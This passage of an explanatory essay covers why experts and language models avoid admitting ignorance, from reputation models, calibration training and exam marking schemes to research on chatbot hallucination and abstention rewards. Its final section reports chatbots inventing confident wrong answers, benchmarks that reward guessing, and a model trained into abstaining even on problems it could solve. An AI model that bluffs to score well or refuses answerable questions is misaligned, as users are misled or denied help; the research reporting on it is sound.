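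Real listeners may be less careful than those in the model. In the photograph experiments, they rated an adviser who had been confidently wrong well below one who had been wrong but unsure. A company that gets similarly angry about wrong guesses, reasonably or not, might get more honesty from checking answers than the model predicts.

*Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (Backus and Little, 2020) works out how much an expert would have to care about the decision itself to stay honest. Suppose the consultant's payoff is her reputation plus the company's decision score multiplied by some weight. By the paper's formulas, the weight in the example would have to be at least 2 to keep her honest without any checks. Checking her answers halves that minimum to 1. If the company checks whether the question was answerable, any weight above zero is enough.

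The supplement also shows that checking the question alone works only if some questions are impossible to answer. If a few experts can answer a hard question, an answer may be a sign of unusual skill, so the company can't treat it as a bluff. Checking both the question and the answer can still work in that case, unless one answer was very likely from the start. Backus and Little think most fields have impossible questions, at least for an expert who claims to be certain.

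In the main model, an expert either knows the answer for certain or knows no more than the company does, so she is never "about 70%" sure. She also knows exactly what she doesn't know, so monitoring never fails and her only problem is deciding what to say. The students in Haifa who confidently named Sydney as the capital of Australia would have given the same wrong answer even if they hadn't cared about their reputation, and checking whether the question was answerable wouldn't have helped them.

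The model also covers only one question. A company that employs a consultant for years could learn more from checking her answers. In the example, a competent consultant who guesses whenever she has to will be right two thirds of the time, and an incompetent one only half the time, so the company could tell them apart from a long record. But a model of a single question can't show whether a long record would also make either of them more willing to say "I don't know".

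### Herding and professional advice

Concern for reputation can distort even informed experts' advice. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled managers who decide one after another whether to invest. Smart managers receive useful information and the others receive noise, but no manager knows which kind she is. Smart managers tend to see the same information, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A manager looks less foolish if she fails along with her colleagues, since they may all just have been unlucky. So the second manager may copy the first even when her own information points the other way. Observers see the two agree and can't tell that the second doubted the decision.

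Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied a single professional adviser in *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006). "Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up. Suppose most people expect the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's own data point to 5%. She knows her data are noisy, so her best guess is perhaps 3%. If her clients took her report as a plain account of her data and judged her by how close it came to the result, she would do better to report something near 3%. Clients who understand this can't take her reports at face value, so they learn only part of what she knows. In this example, the adviser shades her report towards what most people expected, but she doesn't pretend to have information she lacks.

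Reputation can also make experts too cautious. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model a client who always follows safe advice, and follows risky advice more often when the expert has a better reputation. They find that, under a condition on how much outcomes reveal about the expert, experts with better reputations need stronger evidence before they recommend the risky option. Such an expert is withholding a recommendation she has some evidence for, though she may look modest. This is as unhelpful to the client as a bluff, but it may be less dangerous.

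The models differ in what the audience can see and what it treats as a sign of skill. If silence suggests incompetence, experts who care about their reputation will speak. If visible failure damages them most, they will follow the crowd or stay with the safe option. Backus and Little add difficulty as a property of the question, which gives a competent expert a respectable reason not to know.

### Economists who say they are uncertain

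Economists at leading universities do admit doubt in public. The University of Chicago's Initiative on Global Markets regularly asks a panel of them whether they agree with statements about economic policy. They can answer "uncertain", and they rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. *Are economists overconfident?* (Kozlowski and Van Gunten, 2023) analysed the answers of 49 panel members to 241 questions asked up to May 2018. The economists chose "uncertain" 21% of the time, and their average confidence was 5.9.

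These experts don't always bluff. Their confidence varied sensibly. They were less confident when the panel disagreed, and about 0.9 points more confident on questions in their own field. The remedy could explain this, since colleagues read the answers and many of them can tell whether the evidence settles a question. But the same pattern would appear if the economists simply reported what they believed. Kozlowski and Van Gunten didn't measure anyone's concern for reputation. They also didn't compare the answers with later events, so we can't say whether the average confidence of 5.9 was too high. When economists answer "uncertain", they may also mean that the evidence is mixed, which is less embarrassing to say than "I don't know" because it implies that they know the evidence.

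The economists' political views also affected how confident they were, an effect that none of the reputation models includes. Kozlowski and Van Gunten placed the economists on a scale from support for free markets to support for government intervention, and identified the questions that divided them most along that scale. On the most divisive fifth of the questions, the most ideological fifth of the economists were 1.2 points more confident than the least ideological fifth. On the most divisive question, the estimated chance of answering "uncertain" was below 5% for the most ideological economists and about 20% for the least ideological. On neutral questions, the most ideological economists were no more confident than their colleagues.

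The researchers suggest that an ideology makes hard questions feel simple. Someone who thinks mainly about competition may find school vouchers an easy question, while someone who also thinks about poorly informed parents finds it hard. If so, these economists feel no doubt to hide. Checking whether the question was answerable could still show their colleagues that they had claimed too much, but the prospect of being checked wouldn't deter someone who sincerely believes she knows.

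### Other reasons to keep quiet

Scientists often leave out their doubts for reasons that have little to do with looking competent. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes several. Some experts think that putting a number on their doubt would suggest more precision than they have. Others think the doubt is too obvious to mention, or expect the audience to misunderstand it. Some would like to express it but have never learned how. Experts also fear criticism from decision makers who reward bravado or from colleagues who don't want the field's weaknesses exposed, and this is the only one of his main reasons that matches the economists' models.

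Each reason calls for a different response. An expert who doesn't know how to state a probability needs training, which a check on her questions won't provide. Fischhoff recommends that decision makers ask for probabilities about precisely described events, and that organisations protect experts who give them. However, a list of reasons can't show how common each one is, and experts may find it easier to say that the public can't handle uncertainty than to admit that they are worried about their careers.

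Vague wording can hide doubt even when nobody means to bluff. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Readers couldn't have known that the people who agreed on this wording had such different forecasts.

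Experts can also damage their own reputations by leaving numbers out of their warnings. In October 2005, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked specialists how likely it was that bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put the chance at around 10%, while technology experts, who knew less about the disease, gave higher figures. Fischhoff writes that the 10% appeared nowhere in the extensive news coverage. No bird flu pandemic followed, and anyone who had taken the warnings to mean 70% could accuse the health experts of raising a false alarm.

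### Testing reputation in the laboratory

In real careers, the effect of reputation is hard to separate from everything else that shapes what experts say, so *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) studied it in a laboratory game. A reporter received private information about an unknown fact and sent a message about it to an evaluator. The evaluator then learned the truth and judged how well informed the reporter had been. Reporters often misreported their information, even in conditions where honest reporting could, in theory, have been a stable outcome.

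The results only partly match the theory. In an earlier version of the paper by Meloso and colleagues, reporters were more truthful when the fact was harder to predict in advance, as the theory implies. When one answer is much likelier than the other, a reporter whose information points to the unlikely one has good reason to hide it. But many reports were truthful even when lying would have paid better. Evaluators gave too much weight to whether a message had turned out right and seemed to treat accuracy as a sign of honesty. The earlier version concludes that this mistake made misreporting less attractive.

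This supports the idea that people distort what they know to look well informed, but it doesn't show that they avoid saying "I don't know". The reporters had information and chose whether to pass it on truthfully, whereas Backus and Little's consultant has none and must decide whether to admit it. There is little direct experimental evidence on that choice. A suitable test would give some participants nothing to report, let them say so, and vary what the evaluators learn afterwards. If Backus and Little are right, telling evaluators the correct answer wouldn't stop most of the guessing, but telling them whether anyone could have known it would lead more participants, especially competent ones, to admit ignorance.

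## Which feedback and penalties teach people when to hold back?

American weather forecasters have publicly given the chance of rain as a percentage since 1965, and anyone can find out the next day whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's high and low temperatures.

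*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports a much larger check, of 1.4 million US National Weather Service forecasts against two years of records from 734 weather stations. In the colder half of the year, the average day-ahead forecast gave a 20.1% chance of rain or snow, and rain or snow fell 21.8% of the time. In the warmer half, the figures were 18.9% and 22.0%. Forecasts made further ahead were worse. Those made three days before a summer day understated the chance of rain by six percentage points on average.

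Some of this gap may come from how the researchers collected the forecasts. The service's website never showed a 0% chance and rarely showed 10%, so the researchers counted a missing figure as zero. If the forecasters meant 10% on some of those days, their forecasts were more accurate than these averages suggest.

Bickel and colleagues also tested each percentage separately, and most failed. But with this much data, forecasters can fail the test because of errors too small to notice when deciding whether to take an umbrella. If they say 30% on 20,000 occasions, for example, they fail when it rains on fewer than 29.2% or more than 30.8% of them.

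Expert bridge players are well calibrated too. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes a 1987 study in which Gideon Keren asked players how likely they were to win as many tricks as they had promised. The experts' estimates matched their results extremely well, while less experienced players were overconfident. Keren thought the experts did better because they had practised far more at a highly structured task in which they regularly found out whether they had been right.

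### Experts who rarely find out

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, also list racetrack bettors as well calibrated. Their overconfident groups include doctors making diagnoses, cancer specialists predicting the results of clinical trials, and executives predicting the stock market. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right. If the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the illness may have passed on its own.

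Political experts have the same difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) discusses Tetlock's long survey, in which experts remained overconfident and predicted no better than people from outside the field. They had no reward for being accurate, little practice with probabilities, and no quick, clear feedback. More information doesn't make up for that: the paper also cites a 1965 study in which psychologists who learned more about a patient's life grew more confident in their diagnoses without a matching gain in accuracy.

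Theory gives a reason to expect feedback to matter. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a person should always expect to be well calibrated if she knows how all earlier events turned out before making each new judgment. Without that knowledge, she can expect it only if she regards the events as independent of one another. If an expert makes fifty predictions about a country on the assumption that its government is stable, and the government falls, most of the fifty may fail together. A rain forecaster with a mistaken assumption can start to correct it the next morning.

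Comparing professions can't prove that feedback makes the difference, though. Weather forecasters also have computer models and decades of records, and people who are bad at bridge may give it up before they become experts. Forecasters with equally quick feedback can also differ in how well calibrated they are. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found that this commercial broadcaster's forecasts were biased towards rain, especially in the warmer months. Its near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%. The company also avoided forecasts of 50%.

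Forecasters need a reason to correct their errors as well as feedback that shows how far off they are. The Weather Channel could check its forecasts as easily as the government could check its own, but it may have had less reason to correct them, since viewers probably complain more when they get soaked without warning than when they carry an umbrella for nothing.

Pressure to avoid mistakes can also make experts too cautious. An analyst who says 60% when the evidence supports 90% protects himself from blame but tells the government less than he knows. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts in which the analysts were underconfident. They also cite related work in which analysts were most underconfident when they probably faced the most pressure to answer for their judgments.

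### Scoring a probability

A good scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be neither too bold nor too timid. Weather researchers use the Brier score, as the organisers of the forecasting tournament did. For rain they usually count only the probability of rain, so the score runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2:

Brier score = average of (f − d)²,

where f is the stated probability, and d is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better.

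Suppose she privately believes that the chance of rain is p. If she says f, she can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first part, p(1 − p), is the forecaster's uncertainty about the weather, and her forecast can't change it. The second part is the penalty for stating a probability she doesn't believe. It is zero only when f equals p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

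The National Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts scored 0.090 in colder months and 0.110 in warmer months. A forecaster who gave the average chance of rain every day would have scored about 0.17. The service did better because of its resolution, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration can't explain the advantage, because the forecaster who always gave the average would have been perfectly calibrated.

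An imaginary city where it rains on half of all days shows how calibration and resolution combine. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and she scores 0.25. Another says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, it rains at those rates, and he scores 0.09. A third can tell wet days from dry ones equally well but rounds his forecasts to 100% and 0%, so he is wrong one day in ten and scores 0.10.

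His overconfidence worsens his score by only 0.01, so the Brier score gives people little reason to correct small exaggerations. The logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, is much harsher. It depends on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, so anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. That is a strong reason never to say 0% or 100%, but it also means a single careless answer can outweigh years of good ones.

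Even a proper rule encourages honesty only in people who want the best average score. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to say 50%, because it guarantees a score of 0.25. If she is 70% sure of rain and says so, she can expect a better score of 0.21, but she might get 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who wants to win a contest may be tempted to exaggerate his confidence, because a bold forecast that comes true can put him ahead of all the sensible forecasters.

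Something like this may have happened in the tournament, where forecasters could see how they ranked. In its first three years, about 8% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, but only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Moore and colleagues compare people who made extreme forecasts early on to baseball players swinging for a home run.

### Teaching people how sure to be

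Calibration training tries to teach people in an hour or a few weeks what forecasters learn over years at work. In the classic study, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. The participants improved a good deal, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

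Such feedback shows people how their confidence compares with their results over many answers. Outcome feedback gives them only the right answer each time, so they have to work out the comparison themselves. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal compared outcome feedback with several summaries of performance. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback on their calibration improved it.

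Sieck and Arkes found it much harder to reduce overconfidence. They asked people to imagine being lawyers guessing whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill person should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real respondents to a national survey. Participants saw five facts about each juror, such as age and how often the juror attended religious services, then guessed the juror's answer and gave a confidence from 50% to 100%.

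In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors, and half the students learned the right answer after each guess. All the students then judged 60 more jurors without feedback. Among students who had no other help, those who had received feedback were overconfident by 13 percentage points and those who hadn't by 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, some of the 148 participants also saw a graph comparing their average confidence with how often they had been right. The graph didn't reduce their overconfidence either.

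The students may have learned so little from 120 right answers because even a good guess about a stranger's opinion is often wrong, so a mistake doesn't show which part of the reasoning to change. Someone who is right 60% of the time also sees more successes than failures, and may remember the successes better. People shown the graph could tell themselves that the first set of jurors had been unusually tricky.

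In the third experiment, with 75 students, Sieck and Arkes made the graph harder to ignore. After seeing it, students had to type in from memory their average confidence and their percentage of right answers. They also had to say whether they should become more or less confident, and by how much. They could look at the graph again, but the computer wouldn't let them continue until they had entered everything correctly. On the next set of jurors, these students were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 10 for the control group.

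Students who had worked through their graphs reduced the gap by being right more often, not by sounding less sure. In the final part, everyone could consult a statistical formula that predicted the jurors' answers better than most people did. These students consulted it on 68% of the questions, and the others on 48%. Both groups were about 74% confident on average, but the first group was right more often (68% against 64%). They seem to have become more willing to accept help after learning how often they were wrong.

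Sieck and Arkes also tried the exercise without the formula on a separate group. It lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% and had no clear effect on accuracy, so these students were still overconfident by more than 13 points. In the main experiment, the exercise didn't change the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, so it made students more modest about their judgment in general but no better at picking out the answers they should have withheld.

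### An hour of training and a team

Moore and colleagues had more success in the forecasting tournament. They analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, such as who would be the next pope. They randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to guard against being too confident or too cautious. It also tested them and gave them feedback on their confidence. The table gives the results in percent, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

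| Group | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9 | 60.7 | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5 | 61.5 | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8 | 62.9 | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3 | 63.6 | 0.7 |

Training mainly made people less confident, while working in a team mainly made them more accurate. Together they reduced overconfidence to about one percentage point. The benefit of the one-hour training lasted through the forecasting year.

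Even the group with neither was only slightly overconfident. Everyone received regular Brier scores and had to give a probability for every possible outcome, which tends to stop people from focusing on a favourite. Because every group had these features, the comparison can't show how much they helped. The forecasters were also unusual. About a quarter had doctorates, and most spent several hours a week on the tournament for at most a few hundred dollars a year.

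People with three years of forecasting experience were about as well calibrated as those with one, which fits Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that most of the learning happens early. Claiming to know more about a subject wasn't associated with better calibration or accuracy either.

### Does the lesson carry over to other tasks?

The tournament questions covered many countries and topics, so the trained forecasters must have applied their training to new subjects. But they always did the same kind of task, with the same scoring. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that training brought only modest benefits on several related tasks and none on two others.

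Kelly and Mandel's study suggests why such benefits can be unreliable. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course gave the analysts repeated tests with feedback and taught them ways to examine their own doubt. In one exercise, the analysts imagined choosing between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and winning it if a wheel stopped on a winning section. If they had said they were 80% sure, that section covered 80% of the wheel. Anyone who preferred the wheel was less sure than they had said. The course also taught them to assume their answer was wrong and explain how that could have happened.

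Kelly and Mandel then tested the analysts on the populations of large cities. For some questions, the analysts had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. These ranges were much too narrow, containing the true figure only about 56% of the time, averaged over the tests before and after the course. The other questions were true-or-false comparisons of two cities' populations, and the analysts had to say how confident they were in each answer. They were right on these more often than they expected.

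After the course, the analysts gave better ranges but became even more underconfident about the comparisons. The analysts who improved most on one task weren't the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made people less confident in general and hadn't improved their monitoring. The study had no untrained group for comparison, but practice alone wouldn't easily explain why the analysts got better at one task and worse at the other.

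The course would have looked like a great success if the researchers had tested only the ranges. Most people who take such courses are probably overconfident, so a general warning will often help. But someone who has learned only to lower her confidence will hold back too much on subjects she knows well. The course may have had this effect because it paid far more attention to overconfidence than to underconfidence.

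### What a penalty can change

For their experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith built a model of how penalties affect whether people answer a question. In the model, a person finds the best answer she can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if her estimate passes a threshold that depends on the payoffs for right and wrong answers.

A penalty can correct a badly chosen threshold for answering, but it doesn't improve memory. Koriat and Goldsmith note that paying people for right answers generally doesn't help them remember more either.

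Researchers measure the effect of holding back by separating accuracy from quantity. Accuracy is the share of a person's answers that are right, and quantity is the share of all the questions that the person answers correctly. If a witness correctly names three of the five people who were in a room and no one else, her quantity is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her quantity stays the same but her accuracy falls to 75%.

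Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a perfectly calibrated person whose confidence is spread evenly over eleven levels from 0% to 100%. She answers whenever her confidence reaches a set threshold, and the table shows what happens as that threshold rises.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 41% |
| 80% | 27% | 90% | 25% |
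| 100% | 9% | 100% | 9% |

Raising the threshold to 50% adds 25 points of accuracy and lowers quantity by only 9 points, because most of the answers she withholds would have been wrong. Raising it from 50% to 80% adds only 15 points of accuracy and lowers quantity by 16, because most of the additional answers she withholds would have been right.

Koriat and Goldsmith had seen a similar pattern in their earlier experiments with real people. When a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, the option to skip questions raised accuracy by 19 points on average and lowered quantity by only 3. Other participants lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. Their accuracy was another 15 points higher, but their quantity was 13 points lower. A quarter of them made no mistakes.

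The trade-off between accuracy and the number of right answers people give depends on how well they monitor which of their answers are right. Someone who can always tell can reach perfect accuracy by withholding only her wrong answers. If she can't tell at all, a harsh penalty makes her answer less often without making her more accurate.

*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) extended the model to people who give a vaguer answer instead of abstaining. "I don't know" also doesn't have to score zero. In the forecasting tournament, people working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in their group, so it made sense for them to answer only if they expected to do better than a typical forecaster. Under this rule, people have to compare their knowledge with what others know, which is often what matters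 when someone decides whether to give advice or leave it to a colleague.

### Losing marks for wrong answers

Exam boards have used penalties for decades, mainly to stop students from gaining marks by guessing. On a question with four options, the usual penalty is a third of a mark. A student who guesses blindly has one chance in four of being right, so the average result is

1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.

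If she can rule out one option, a guess among the other three is worth

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

If she can rule out two answers, guessing is worth a third of a mark on average. A student who wants the highest average score should therefore answer whenever she knows anything useful. This marking scheme, often called negative marking, removes the average gain from blind guessing, but it doesn't reward saying "I don't know" when a student is only 40% sure. To make students hold back until they are 75% sure, a wrong answer would have to lose three marks.

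Many students understandably don't follow this arithmetic. Suppose a student can rule out one option on each of nine questions. If she guesses on all of them, she gains one mark on average, but there is a 38% chance that she will lose marks overall. If she hates losing marks more than she enjoys gaining them, she may prefer the safety of leaving the questions blank, even though it lowers her expected grade.

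Two students who know the same things can then get different marks, because the exam partly measures their attitude to risk. If each can rule out one option on 18 questions, the one who guesses will score two marks more on average than the one who leaves them blank.

In an experiment published in 2014, the economist Katherine Baldiga found that everyone answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty. When they carried a small penalty, women skipped more questions than men, but only if the test was presented as an SAT, the American college entrance exam. The women knew as much as the men and were about as confident, and differences in willingness to take risks explained only part of the gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge.

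Baldiga, writing as Katherine Coffman, and David Klinowski later studied what happened when Chile stopped taking marks off for wrong answers on its national college entrance exam. They reported in 2020 that the change had greatly reduced the gap between how many questions women and men skipped. It had also narrowed the gap in their scores, mainly among the strongest students.

Removing the penalty is fairer to cautious students, but it brings back the kind of test that Kalai and colleagues blame for bluffing. Some of the cautious students may have judged their own knowledge well but required as much certainty as a pharmacist should when checking a dose, where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer.

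### Marks for knowing how sure you are

Confidence-based marking is meant to avoid this choice between punishing caution and encouraging guesses. Students answer every question and say how sure they are, and their marks depend on both. Tony Gardner-Medwin developed a well-known version with three confidence levels for medical students at University College London.

| Confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
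|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Middle | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

A student with a chance p of being right can expect p marks at the low level, 4p − 2 at the middle level and 9p − 6 at the high level. The low level is therefore best when p is below two thirds, the middle level when p is between two thirds and 80%, and the high level when p is above 80%. A student who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 marks at the low level, 0.8 at the middle and 0.3 at the high, so she should choose the middle level. If she exaggerates her confidence and chooses the high level, she loses half a mark on average.

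The scheme works like a simple proper scoring rule, with three confidence levels instead of a full range of probabilities. A student with a weak hunch can give it at the low level without risking a penalty, so she has no reason to leave a blank. The teacher can also see which wrong answers a student was sure of, which matters for future doctors because a confident mistake about a drug is more worrying than a gap the student knows about.

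Gardner-Medwin let students practise the scheme on computers before using it in exams. He reported that their marks measured knowledge more reliably than a simple count of right answers, and that men and women used the confidence levels equally well. The second result is encouraging after the experience with negative marking, though practice might also teach students to leave fewer blanks in an ordinary exam.

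Students still give up marks by being cautious under this scheme, but usually fewer. A student who is 85% sure gives up a quarter of a mark on average by choosing the middle confidence level, compared with 0.8 marks by leaving a four-option question blank under the usual penalty. But better exam marks don't show that students will judge their doubts more accurately when they treat patients. On the wards, nobody will ask them to choose a confidence level, and they may wait weeks to find out whether they were right.

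## Can rewards and penalties in training teach a language model to hold back?

Developers mark a language model's answers in training much as an exam board marks students', but they can do it many thousands of times and set the penalty for a wrong answer as high as they like. Yet models still make things up after post-training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

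### Facts that appear only once

A pretrained model would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing writing true statements with judging whether given statements are true. Any model that predicts text can be used for judging, because it assigns each statement a probability and a user can accept those above some cut-off. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is, roughly, at least twice its error rate in judging a set of statements that is half true and half false. If the training text never mentions a woman's birthday, for example, the model can't judge whether 3 March is more likely than 9 May, so it will also make mistakes when it writes about her birthday.

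The proof applies to models whose probabilities broadly match the text they learned from, which is the goal of pretraining. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would predict what people write very poorly.

A language model's expected error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she has seen only once, about 20% of her future sightings will probably be of species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many others won't appear at all, and the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely be wrong about capital cities,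 because each appears in the text many times.

Some errors don't come from rare facts. Models have often invented references, even though people mention published books and articles repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Models also miscount the letters in words because they process text in chunks rather than single letters.

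### Why models keep guessing

Post-training has reduced these errors a good deal. Kalai and colleagues argue that some remain because developers compare models by accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right. They show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The table gives the results in percent.

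| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Its accuracy on the plain questions had been lower only because it held back more often.

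### Stating the marks in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, a model might be told that a wrong answer loses a point, so it should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. They tested this in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

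Each model answered with and without a simple check against invented answers. In the check, the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. When the model is told in the question that there is no penalty, it picks the better of the two answers instead. The table shows points per 100 questions, without the check and then with it.

| Model | Marks not stated, no penalty | Marks stated, no penalty | Marks stated, penalty of 1 |
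|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, then 61 | 71, then 73 | 46, then 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49, then 42 | 50, then 51 | 18, then 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49, then 36 | 49, then 51 | 22, then 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, then 34 | 46, then 47 | 14, then 17 |

The check lowered every model's score on the usual kind of test, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every model's score when the questions stated how answers would be marked.

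Kalai and colleagues also calculated what the answers to the plain questions would have scored with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Those scores and the accuracy figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro left about 1% of the questions unanswered, Grok 4 about 4%, GPT-5 about 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. Gemini got a little over a quarter of its answers wrong, and the other three got nearly half of theirs wrong.

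All four models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better to answer nothing. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. The students in Haifa also adjusted too little to a high penalty, but they roughly broke even.

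These four models came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better. SimpleQA questions are also meant to be hard, and a chatbot with web search could look up many of the answers. Some developers have started to change their scoring. Kalai and colleagues mention a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Their experiment shows that such scores favour a more careful model, but they didn't train any models, so it can't show how well a model would learn from this scoring.

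### Three rewards instead of two

Warning a model about penalties may not be enough to make it hold back. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) asked leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and warned them of severe penalties for mistakes. The models almost never abstained. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer. That conclusion is probably too strong, since the four models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the stated penalties, but the result gives developers a reason to change the training itself.

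In much of today's reinforcement learning, a model writes a group of replies to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why two rewards aren't enough for this. Suppose a model writes two replies to a question, "I don't know" and an invented answer. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else −1, both replies score −1. Neither beats the average, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. *TruthRL* gives abstaining a reward of its own:

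- a right answer earns 1
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −1.

The two replies now score 0 and −1. "I don't know" is above their average of −0.5, so training makes it more likely. If the model had also written two right answers, the scores would be 1, 1, 0 and −1. "I don't know" would then be below the average of 0.25, so training would make it less likely. The same reward can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it never gets right and to answer those it usually gets right.

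Reinforced Hesitation, a method from Mohamadi and colleagues, allows a penalty of any size for wrong answers. A penalty of 3 means a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90%. A model with an 80% chance of being right should therefore answer when the penalty is 3 but abstain when it is 9.

One approach is to train a separate model for each penalty. When one model answers "I don't know", the question passes to another trained with a different penalty, much as a junior doctor refers a patient to a specialist.

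### When a model stops answering

In practice, training with three rewards can go badly wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small open model on school mathematics problems. Before training, it got 70.1% of its answers right. At that rate, answering and abstaining earn the same reward on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They tried penalties below and above this figure, then tested the model on 500 new problems.

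| Penalty | Accuracy at which answering pays | "I don't know" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (a quarter of 2.34) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.4 (four times 2.34) | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

The model had abstained on 2% of the problems before training, so the three lower penalties changed little. After training with the highest penalty, it abstained on nearly all of them, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, even though answering those would almost certainly have earned a point.

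Unlike a sensible student, the model did not keep answering the easy problems, because training doesn't set a separate rule for each problem. Every step adjusts the same network, so failures on hard problems also make "I don't know" more likely on easy ones. With a penalty of 9.4, the average answer at first lost about 2.1 points, so training overall pushed the model strongly towards abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in a separate logic task, where a training step on one problem moved the model's verdict on all the others by almost the same amount.

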